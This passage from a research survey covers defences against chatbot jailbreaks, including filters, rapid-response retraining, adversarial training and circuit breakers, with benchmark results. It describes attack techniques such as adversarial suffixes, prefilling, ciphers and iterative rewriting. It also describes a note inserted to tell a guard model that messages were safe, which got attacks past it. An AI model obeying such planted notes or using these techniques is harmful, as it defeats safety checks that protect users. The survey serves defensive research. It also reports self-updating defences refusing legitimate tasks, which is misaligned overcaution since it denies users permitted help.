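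The most important assumption is that the provider hears about every attack. The provider never fixes attacks that nobody reports, so they accumulate. If attackers keep one working attack a week to themselves, after ten weeks there are ten open attacks on top of those in the table, however fast the provider works. A broader fix, though, may stop attacks that the provider has never seen.

### What a string block is good for

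A string block is still worth having because it needs almost no computation and causes very few false refusals. Those refusals mostly affect people who quote the string for some other reason, such as someone who pastes WIRED's article into a chatbot and asks for a summary.

Blocking a published string also stops people who copy it. If Kolter is right about why the companies acted, a large number of people were pasting the same string from the news, and one line of code stopped them all. Making a new string was much harder. Jain and colleagues estimate that the original attack used 513,000 model evaluations, and they note that one string can take hours to produce even on several graphics processors. Once the published string was blocked, people without the equipment or skill to make their own may have had no working attack until somebody posted another.

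The stakes were also fairly low. WIRED described the chatbots' answers as generic and apparently harmless, and Kolter noted that instructions for hot-wiring a car are already on the internet. He said the suffixes had stopped working on ChatGPT for a time that autumn, when the chatbot would begin an answer and then retract it. He believed, but couldn't confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with normal use. He thought stronger defences probably weren't worth the drawbacks for a chatbot, but would be for systems that read and act on text from strangers.

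## Fixing a technique after seeing a few examples

A string block stops copies of one text and a perplexity filter stops gibberish, but neither does much against a readable jailbreak that people can reword. A provider that fixes such jailbreaks one at a time will stay behind attackers unless each fix also covers attacks nobody has sent yet. Peng and colleagues argue that providers can achieve this by learning to block a whole technique from a handful of examples soon after it appears, an approach they call rapid response.

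### The case for fast repair

Researchers have mostly tried to build systems that resist every attack from the day of release, and Peng and colleagues argue that this approach has a poor record. They point to representation rerouting, a 2024 defence that changes how a model processes harmful material. Outsiders publicly broke it within hours. Peng and colleagues see the same pattern in image recognition, where a decade of work and thousands of papers have produced few defences that last. If nobody can build a system that persistent attackers can't break, they reason, providers should watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole class of attack soon after seeing an example.

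Image researchers had made a similar case earlier that year. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, observe that defenders usually train against one narrow kind of alteration to an image, so an attacker can simply use another kind. Even among defences meant to cover many kinds, the best one they cite withstood the worst attack in a broad test only 3.3% of the time. They partly blame the usual definition of success, under which a defender who loses once has lost, and nothing is said about recovery. They propose a property called adversarial resilience, which a defence has if it meets four conditions:

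- Its error on kinds of attack it has already met stays below a limit δₖ.
- Its error on a new kind of attack stays below a looser limit δᵤ.
- Within a short time Δt of the new attack's arrival, its error on that attack also falls below δₖ.
- Its error on ordinary inputs stays below a limit δ_c throughout.

Suppose the bookshop from earlier sets δₖ at 2%, δᵤ at 30%, Δt at one day and δ_c at 1%. A customer invents a trick that gets the culprit's name 25% of the time. The chatbot is resilient if the shop cuts that rate to 2% by the next day without refusing more than 1% of honest customers or letting old tricks work again. Under the older standard, which has a single limit of 2%, the chatbot fails as soon as the trick works.

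Dai and colleagues list jailbreaking among the applications, but they define a goal without offering a method that reaches it. They name several obstacles. A defender who sees only incoming messages doesn't know which ones are attacks. Attackers can poison a system that learns from its users by sending it misleading examples. Learning to resist a new attack can make a model forget how to resist an old one, and training against attacks has usually taken many examples.

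The failure of fixed defences is a good reason to prepare for repairs, but it is only weak evidence that repairs will work, because attackers can go after a repaired filter too. The conditions also require some resistance to previously unseen attacks, so quick repair doesn't remove the need for a reasonably strong system from the start.

### From one jailbreak to a retrained filter

Rapid response starts when the provider discovers that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, but not in time to block it. This may be because the answer appears on the user's screen word by word, or because a careful check takes too long.

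The provider then needs more examples than the one it has. Peng and colleagues gave a language model (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new jailbreak that applied it to the new request. They call this step jailbreak proliferation and made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Some attempts went wrong. For example, one meant to encode a request about hacking into a network decoded to a muddled question about securing access to it.

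Finally, the provider uses the enlarged set and harmless messages to update a defence that checks inputs before the chatbot answers. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing this. Three use a safeguard classifier, which in two cases is a language model called a guard.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How well it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless messages | Strong on the same kind of attack, much weaker on variants |
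| Fine-tuned guard | The defender trains the guard further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless messages | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model learns to separate attacks from harmless messages, using lists of numbers that represent their meaning | Improved with more examples, but weaker on variants |
| Few-shot guard | The guard sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new message | Lost less on variants than the patterns or the embedding classifier |
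| Defensive prompt | A language model writes a short reminder, which the system adds to messages resembling a known attack | Good at first, but gained little from generated examples |

Kolter thought companies had used regular expressions against the published suffix. Here a model tried to write one for each observed or generated attack, and the filter blocked any message that matched at least one. After one example of each strategy, this cut the success rate of the same kind of attack by a factor of more than 15. But a regular expression matches particular wording, so it is less effective when an attacker changes the wording.

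### The tests

The six strategies in the benchmark were published methods that need no access to a model's weights. In one, a program keeps rewriting the request until the chatbot complies. Of the other five, one buries the request in a routine task such as completing code, one asks the chatbot to attach a warning instead of refusing, and one fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Another leads the conversation towards the subject over several turns, and the last puts the request in a cipher. Peng and colleagues also prepared an altered version of each strategy, for example by misspelling sensitive words or adding more examples of compliance.

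They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each paired with Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta. The attacks that the defences learned from, the test attacks and the altered versions each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a defence couldn't succeed just by memorising forbidden subjects. They used harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to measure how the defences affected honest users.

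The 240-fold and 15-fold reductions mentioned earlier are the fine-tuned guard's averages across the three models, after one example of each strategy. The average attack success rate against the guard, over both kinds of test, was 12% with no generated examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. For the smaller batches, the team repeated the examples until the training set was the same size, so the improvement must have come from the variety of the examples, not from longer training. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped less. Going from 8 billion parameters to 405 billion cut attack success by about 40%, though not steadily.

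After fine-tuning, the guard refused slightly more WildChat messages. But its training set also contained WildChat messages, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard was probably learning to recognise that collection as well as attacks. Refusals could increase more on other traffic.

Averages also make a defence look stronger than it is. Dai and colleagues suggest that security work should usually measure the worst case, since attackers will keep using whatever still gets through. An attacker who can choose the best remaining strategy against the weakest model will do at least as well as the 1.3% average, and probably better.

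### Suffixes and attackers who respond

The benchmark's six strategies did not include adversarial suffixes found with gradients, the attack that had made the problem urgent in 2023. A language model asked to imitate one of these nonsense strings would probably produce more nonsense, and few of the imitations would work as attacks. They might still be useful for training a filter, which only has to recognise the type of attack, but the benchmark did not test this.

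Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that had seen no suffixes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, they trained it on jailbreaks written by people, updating it weekly for months, then tried it on suffixes from the 2023 search method and on attacks from AutoDAN, another automated search. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a small open-weight model, the detector caught 14% of those with suffixes and 10% of those from AutoDAN. This doesn't refute rapid response, which would have trained on an example of each, but it shows how much damage a new method could do before anyone notices the first example.

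The altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' benchmark were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker whose old trick stopped working would try changes until one got through. The benchmark includes a small example of this. Llama Guard 2 blocked every attack that filled the prompt with examples of compliance, so the team added a note telling the guard that each message was safe. The attack then got past the guard, because the guard is itself a language model and tends to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a provider fixes jailbreaks may be able to design attacks around the process.

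Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested static defences against two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which read the system's replies and revise their prompts. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with no defence, 97.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with SafeHarbor, a guard that looks up safety rules in a stored collection. X-Teaming's success rates were 50%, 39.9% and 35.2%. Llama Guard 3 does much better against fixed attacks, cutting the success rate on plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%.

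### Defences that keep updating

A single repair is one step in a longer process, and several groups have since tried to automate all of it. Their methods differ in where the new examples come from and who decides that an example is an attack.

#### Learning from the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues first measured how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their data contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

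They then had the detector label each week's new messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and trained a new version on those labels without correcting them. At a setting where it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that never changed. Retraining on correct labels every week did no better, so human labelling was unnecessary, at least while the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise this week's.

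Self-training didn't help when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. With 1% of harmless messages flagged, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that never retrained. The main result is also somewhat optimistic. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly from only 76 prompts on a sharing website, in proportion to their popularity, and gave each one a different harmful request, so the detector saw many of the same texts repeatedly. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

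To catch unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that judges a prompt by its effect. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak wrapper from the request inside it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper and sends them to a small model. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the wrapper is probably a jailbreak. This system caught 79% of the successful suffixes and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, compared with 14% and 10% for the self-trained detector. It is too slow and error-prone to use as the main filter, and it works only after the model has answered. But it can find the early example of a new attack that rapid response needs to get started.

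#### Generating harmless examples in the same disguise

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) notes that an older Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but far fewer of the same requests in unfamiliar disguises. Its method flags messages that look unlike the guard's training data, then trains the guard on them. This misses harmful messages that look ordinary. When Ming, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the detector flagged nothing in two new categories of misinformation, so the guard never adapted to them.

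Ming and colleagues built a system for updating the guard sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. People confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then work out how the attack disguises requests and apply the same disguise to requests the company has already labelled, producing about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

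The harmless half of the training set fixes a problem that Peng and colleagues' method could easily have. If every role-playing message in a filter's training data is an attack, the filter can learn to block all role-play. Before its update, Sangfor's guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play messages but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After training on both kinds, it caught 97.7% of the harmful messages and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

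The tests also show that fixes generalised well within a technique but poorly beyond it. Ming and colleagues report F1 scores out of 100, which fall both when a filter misses attacks and when it blocks harmless messages. On requests disguised as mathematical notation, the original guard scored 58. After five updates for other threats, including two for other jailbreak techniques, it scored 69. An update aimed at the mathematical disguise raised the score to 97, and the guard also scored 92 on attacks of the same type devised by researchers outside Sangfor. One would expect this pattern if each guard mostly learns the form of the attack.

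The method trains a fresh model each round on the examples kept from all earlier rounds, which deals with the forgetting that Dai and colleagues worried about. The guard's scores on old threats stayed above 94 through the last update. The researchers, several of whom work for Sangfor, didn't test the guard against an attacker who probes each new version. The method also failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

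#### Writing rules instead of retraining

Le and colleagues' own system, Self-Evolving Defense, does not change the model's weights. After each task, it calls the same model again to judge from the whole exchange whether the result was harmful. If it was, the system writes a rule saying what to look for and how to respond, and groups it with related rules under a more general one. Before later tasks, it finds the most relevant rules and adds them to the model's instructions.

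The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model and attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 29.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
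| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The gain is very large on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was easy to attack. On the other two models, where fewer attacks worked in the first place, the system ended up at about the same level, and in two cases it beat SafeHarbor by less than two percentage points. The remaining attacks seem to be ones that this kind of rule doesn't stop or that arrived before the system had a rule for them.

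Showing a model past attacks gives most of the benefit, and generalising from them adds more. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, showing the model stored successful attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning the attacks into rules lowered it to 28%, and grouping those rules under general ones lowered it to 18%. Peng and colleagues generalised from one example to a class of attacks by writing many variants, and Le and colleagues did so by writing an abstract description. Both methods worked much better than storing the examples alone.

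Le and colleagues also tested whether the system has to keep learning. Against X-Teaming on GLM-5.2, they froze the rules after the first 100 harmful requests and let the attack continue. Over the whole run, 23.4% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 13.4% with frozen rules and 9.4% with rules that kept growing. The rules learned from the first 100 requests therefore gave about 70% of the improvement. But the attack program was the same throughout, and its later attempts probably resembled its earlier ones. The frozen rules would look worse if the attack method changed, and Le and colleagues expect the system to do less well on attacks unlike those it has seen.

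Rules learned from harmful agent tasks also affected harmless ones, raising refusals from 0% to 5.1% and lowering performance from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the system kept learning from the harmless tasks, performance fell further, to 63.1%. The judge had marked some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the system wrote rules against them. Self-updating defences can therefore start refusing more even when no one is attacking them.

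#### Examples from public collections and from a trained attacker

Some systems look for attacks outside their own traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at a chosen interval, such as weekly, and adds what it finds to the collections its guard consults. It picks datasets partly by popularity, so it will mostly learn attacks that are already well known. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs its guard with a program that keeps devising new attacks, and trains the guard on them. The guard caught 95.0% of unsafe material on average across nine benchmarks, but this figure doesn't measure how often it blocks harmless messages.

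### When fast repair is enough

Peng and colleagues don't claim that rapid response suits every kind of misuse. It depends on the provider finding out about a jailbreak before malicious users have used it much. Rewards for reporting weaknesses can help, and so can monitoring, particularly if most people who find jailbreaks are harmless and use the same methods as those who aren't. As in the earlier model of arrivals and repairs, the provider can't respond to an attack that nobody notices. The provider must also be able to test and release an update quickly.

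Automating the first step makes the system faster but easier to mislead. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples. Piet and colleagues found no such problem with self-labelling, but nobody in their data was trying to mislead the system. With a person confirming threats, developers can realistically repair a small guard within a day, but probably not within minutes.

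Whether a day is fast enough depends on how much an attacker can do in that time. Suppose an attacker needs 200 useful answers for a long technical project and asks 20 questions a day. If the provider closes each jailbreak after a day, the attacker has to find ten, each different enough to escape the earlier fixes. If the provider takes ten days, one jailbreak is enough. These numbers are invented, but many of the worst misuses, including the long projects that worry Sharma and colleagues, are thought to need this kind of sustained help.

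Peng and colleagues add that people may try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting a chatbot to swear, before they use it for anything dangerous. That would warn the provider while little harm has been done. The provider would get no such warning from a careful attacker who keeps a jailbreak private until making a dangerous request. Where one answer is enough to cause serious harm, a defence that has to learn from successful attacks comes too late, and the provider needs one that stops the attack the first time.

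## Training the model itself to resist a class of attacks

To stop an attack the first time someone tries it, the developer has to prepare the model in advance, usually through adversarial training. Circuit breakers, an alternative from 2024, disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material.

Most of the basic experiments date from 2024 and used open-weight models with two to eight billion parameters, which were small even then. The attack success rates they measured are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the experiments compared similar models with and without a defence, against attacks that were and weren't included in training, so they still show how far each kind of protection extends.

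### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Suppose the bookshop could release any of three versions of its chatbot, and its testers know two tricks for getting it to reveal the culprit's name. The table shows how often each trick works on each version.

| Version | Jumbled suffix | Role-play | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |

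The shop should judge each version by its worst case and release version C. Version B has a lower average attack success rate (17.5% against 20%), but its highest rate is worse than C's. If the testers had known only about jumbled suffixes, they would have picked B, and role-playing customers would have succeeded 30% of the time.

Adversarial training makes this choice over all the settings of a model's parameters. Researchers who work on image recognition write the problem as

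min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an input, y is the answer the developer wants, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over the training examples. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and the developer defines the class of attack by choosing T(x), the set of changes the search may try. The inner search (max) finds the worst change for the current model, and the outer step (min) adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on it. The search then has to run again because the model has changed.

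For a chatbot, the inner search usually looks for the change δ that makes one particular harmful answer h as likely as possible. The outer step then lowers

−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | u)

where p(r | x + δ) is the probability that the model answers the altered request with the refusal r. The first term rewards refusing, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The third preserves ordinary helpfulness by training the model to give a good answer a to a harmless prompt u. Without it, the model could do perfectly by refusing everything.

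If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.05 and the harmful answer 0.6, the first two terms add up to 3.00 − 0.51 = 2.49. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.1, which brings the sum to 0.69 − 2.30 = −1.61. Cutting the harmful answer from 0.1 to 0.001 would lower the sum by a further 4.61, although the answer was already unlikely. The second term can therefore dominate training, and the model then starts refusing harmless requests. To counter this, developers of these methods cap the term or use a version that levels off.

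### Training on text attacks

In 2023, Jain and colleagues left machine-made suffixes out of their training because generating them took too much computation. The 2023 suffix search took about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to produce one suffix for a model with seven billion parameters. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, introduced R2D2, a way to include suffixes with less computation. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks instead of starting afresh each time. At each training step, it improves eight of them slightly against the current model and trains the model on the results. Every 50 steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. A run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight processors.

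They started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot that others had built from the same model with similar code. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against each of these and a third chatbot, Llama 2 7B Chat. Only the suffix search was part of R2D2's training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
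| Suffix search on the model itself | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| Suffixes transferred from other models | 61.1 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 nearly eliminated successful attacks of the kind used in its training, and it helped a lot against hand-written jailbreaks. It did little against PAIR and TAP, whose attacks are readable text. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks to give general protection.

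The size of the gains also depends on which model R2D2 is compared with. Zephyr hardly refused anything, complying with 83% of one large group of harmful requests even without an attack. Llama 2, with only Meta's ordinary safety training for chatbots, resisted every attack except suffixes much better than R2D2 did. Meta's training covered a wide range of requests, while R2D2's focused on the inputs that one search program could find.

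At first, R2D2 seemed only slightly less helpful than comparable models. On MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's conversation out of 10, it got 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. But Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, measured a larger gap, with 5.7 for R2D2 and 7.3 for Zephyr. They also noticed that the harmful requests in the training data were nearly all blunt commands, such as "Give instructions", and that R2D2 had learned to refuse blunt commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. R2D2 answered 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, while Zephyr answered all of them.

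Standard knowledge tests had missed this because testers usually run them without the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and the model's refusals depended on that formatting. The model could therefore look helpful in tests without the formatting and safe in tests with it, but it was not both in either case.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Searching for attacks in text is difficult because an attacker can only change a token by replacing it with another whole token, so the search must try large numbers of candidates. But before a model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Those numbers can shift by any amount, so the search can use gradients to find directly which way to move them.

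Xhonneux and colleagues ran the inner search on embeddings, using ten steps and limiting how far each token's embedding could move. The altered input generally doesn't correspond to any text a person could type, so they tested whether a model that learns to resist such inputs also resists attacks written in actual text.

R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update a suffix once, while a complete embedding attack needs 20. The team counted about 166 million passes for a full R2D2 training run and 0.2 to 0.6 million for their own methods, a difference of at least 299 times. The R2D2 count assumes 2,000 training steps, but the HarmBench paper describes 500, so the real difference may be smaller, though still very large.

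The method has two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses the three-part loss above, with seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting and h is how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, compared with the original model. With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, so training stops pushing once the refusal is clearly more likely than the harmful answer, and the model stays close to the original.

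The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests that succeeded before and after training, and the change in the MT-Bench score. The training included no text attacks.

| Model and method | Suffix search | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
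| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

The protection carried over from embeddings to text in every model and for most attacks. Training the same way without the embedding attacks brought no gain, so the protection must have come from those attacks. PAIR was again the hardest attack to stop. CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral, a difference of five requests out of 40.

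Helpfulness fell in every case, by more than a point on Gemma and Zephyr. Most of the trained models still answered nearly all of the blunt harmless requests that R2D2 had handled poorly, but Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT answered only 65%, down from 97.5%. Allowing larger perturbations made the models harder to attack and less useful, and at the extreme the model resisted attacks well but was useless.

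Later work has tried to improve protection against attacks like PAIR. *MixAT* (2025) adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this line of work, reports that MixAT's running time is about the same as that of CAT and CAPO. The same review cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on short suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones. Developers could therefore use less compute for suffix training, although such training doesn't help with attacks that aren't suffixes.

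*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, to study why embedding training works. It aims to explain why training against inputs that nobody can type should protect a model against typed prompts.

### Training on perturbed activations

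A model processes an embedding through a series of layers, each of which passes a new list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In latent adversarial training, the inner search changes these activations partway through the model. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features, so a change there might stand in for many wordings of a request, including ones that no text search would find. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

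Their search changed activations only at the positions of the user's prompt, at four layers spread through the model, and within a set distance at each layer. As in the other methods, it looked for changes that made a harmful answer likely, and the model then learned to refuse despite them. An older version, which looked for any change that made the model worse at its task, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

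The table gives their results for Llama 3. The middle column shows a model given extra refusal training without adversarial attacks. The last column shows a model whose training also included embedding and activation attacks.

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
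| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Suffix search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance plus a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This was the most effective attack both before and after the training. None of the attacks were included in the training, and the extra refusal training seems to have made the model more vulnerable to one of them, PAIR.

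The training lowered the model's MMLU score by about two and a half points. The harmless requests resembled the harmful ones in style, so the 99.8% result suggests that this model hadn't learned to refuse blunt commands as R2D2 had. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about a thirty-sixth of the processor time. R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes, but processor time is a more practical measure of the saving.

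The contribution of the activation attacks is harder to judge because the Llama 3 experiment didn't include a model trained on embedding attacks alone, and those could account for some or even most of the gain. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their results as supporting, but not confirming, the idea that the method removes the mechanisms that produce harmful answers. They also found the method hard to tune, and the results depended heavily on the choice of layers and perturbation size. They report that the Llama 3 model was relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they managed it with a request framed as schoolwork.

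Success rates from these three lines of work are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues showed that changing only the length of the answers being tested could change an attack success rate by up to 30%. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different automatic grader and estimate that in some cases most of the successes it recorded were false. The comparisons within each table are more reliable.

### Circuit breakers

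Adversarial training needs example attacks, but *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024) proposes a defence that doesn't. Zou, Phan and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original suffix attack, argue that a model has to represent harmful content internally while writing it, however an attacker got the model to do so. If training scrambles those representations, the answer should break down whatever the prompt looked like. The main version of this technique is representation rerouting, which Peng and colleagues give as an example of a defence that outsiders broke within hours.

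Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, usually with the request removed, because a model that saw the request might simply refuse and never form the representations that the training is meant to change. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look alarming and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals. The team keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its representations with those of the model in training, r_old and r_new. The two loss terms are

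L_break = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)) for harmful text

L_keep = ‖r_old − r_new‖ for harmless text

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is computed by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the two lengths. Suppose the original model represents a harmful passage as (3, 4), which has length 5. Real representations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the penalty does.

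| New representation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8) | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 / (5 × 5) = −1 | 0 |

Doubling the list to (6, 8) doesn't reduce the penalty, because only the direction counts. The penalty falls to zero once the new representation is at right angles to the old one, and it stays at zero if the angle grows wider. The team chose this stopping point because it makes the new representation unrelated to the old one without forcing it in any particular direction.

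The second term is the Euclidean distance that the model's representation of a harmless input moves during training. If the representation of a soup recipe moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it doesn't move, the penalty is zero. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two terms. At step t of T, L_break has weight α(1 − t/2T) and L_keep has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with all the weight on breaking harmful representations and gradually shifts it toward preserving harmless ones, until the two weights are equal.

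Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These are some of their results, as percentages of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Suffix search | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
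| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 still did slightly better against the suffix search, the one attack it had trained on. Circuit breakers did far better against PAIR and prefilling and barely changed the MT-Bench scores. The results on held-out attacks were the best evidence yet that a developer could harden a model against attacks in general, not just against a particular search program.

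On the WildChat conversations, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. With Llama 3's increase, a bookshop that received 5,000 harmless questions a day would refuse 200 more of them. A probe that read the representations and stopped the answer left the model unchanged, but it did somewhat worse at the same refusal rate.

Circuit breakers, like the bookshop's answer-checker, cover a class of content, which is limited by the harmful answers in the training set. The team trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested it on the others. Protection was strong within the training category, and in other categories it depended on how similar they were to that one. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalised better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore still have to predict which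 harmful subjects to include in training, though they no longer have to predict the attacks.

### The re-evaluation

The embedding attack was meant to be the toughest test. The attacker sets the embeddings directly, with no limit on how far they move, which assumes a far stronger attacker than one who can only type prompts. The attack's 9.6% success rate therefore seemed remarkably low.

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the test had been too weak. A few simple changes to the same attack, without further tuning, raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they also collected 20 answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful, the rate was 100% on both models. They checked a sample of the grader's decisions by hand and found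 that the reported rates were probably not too high.

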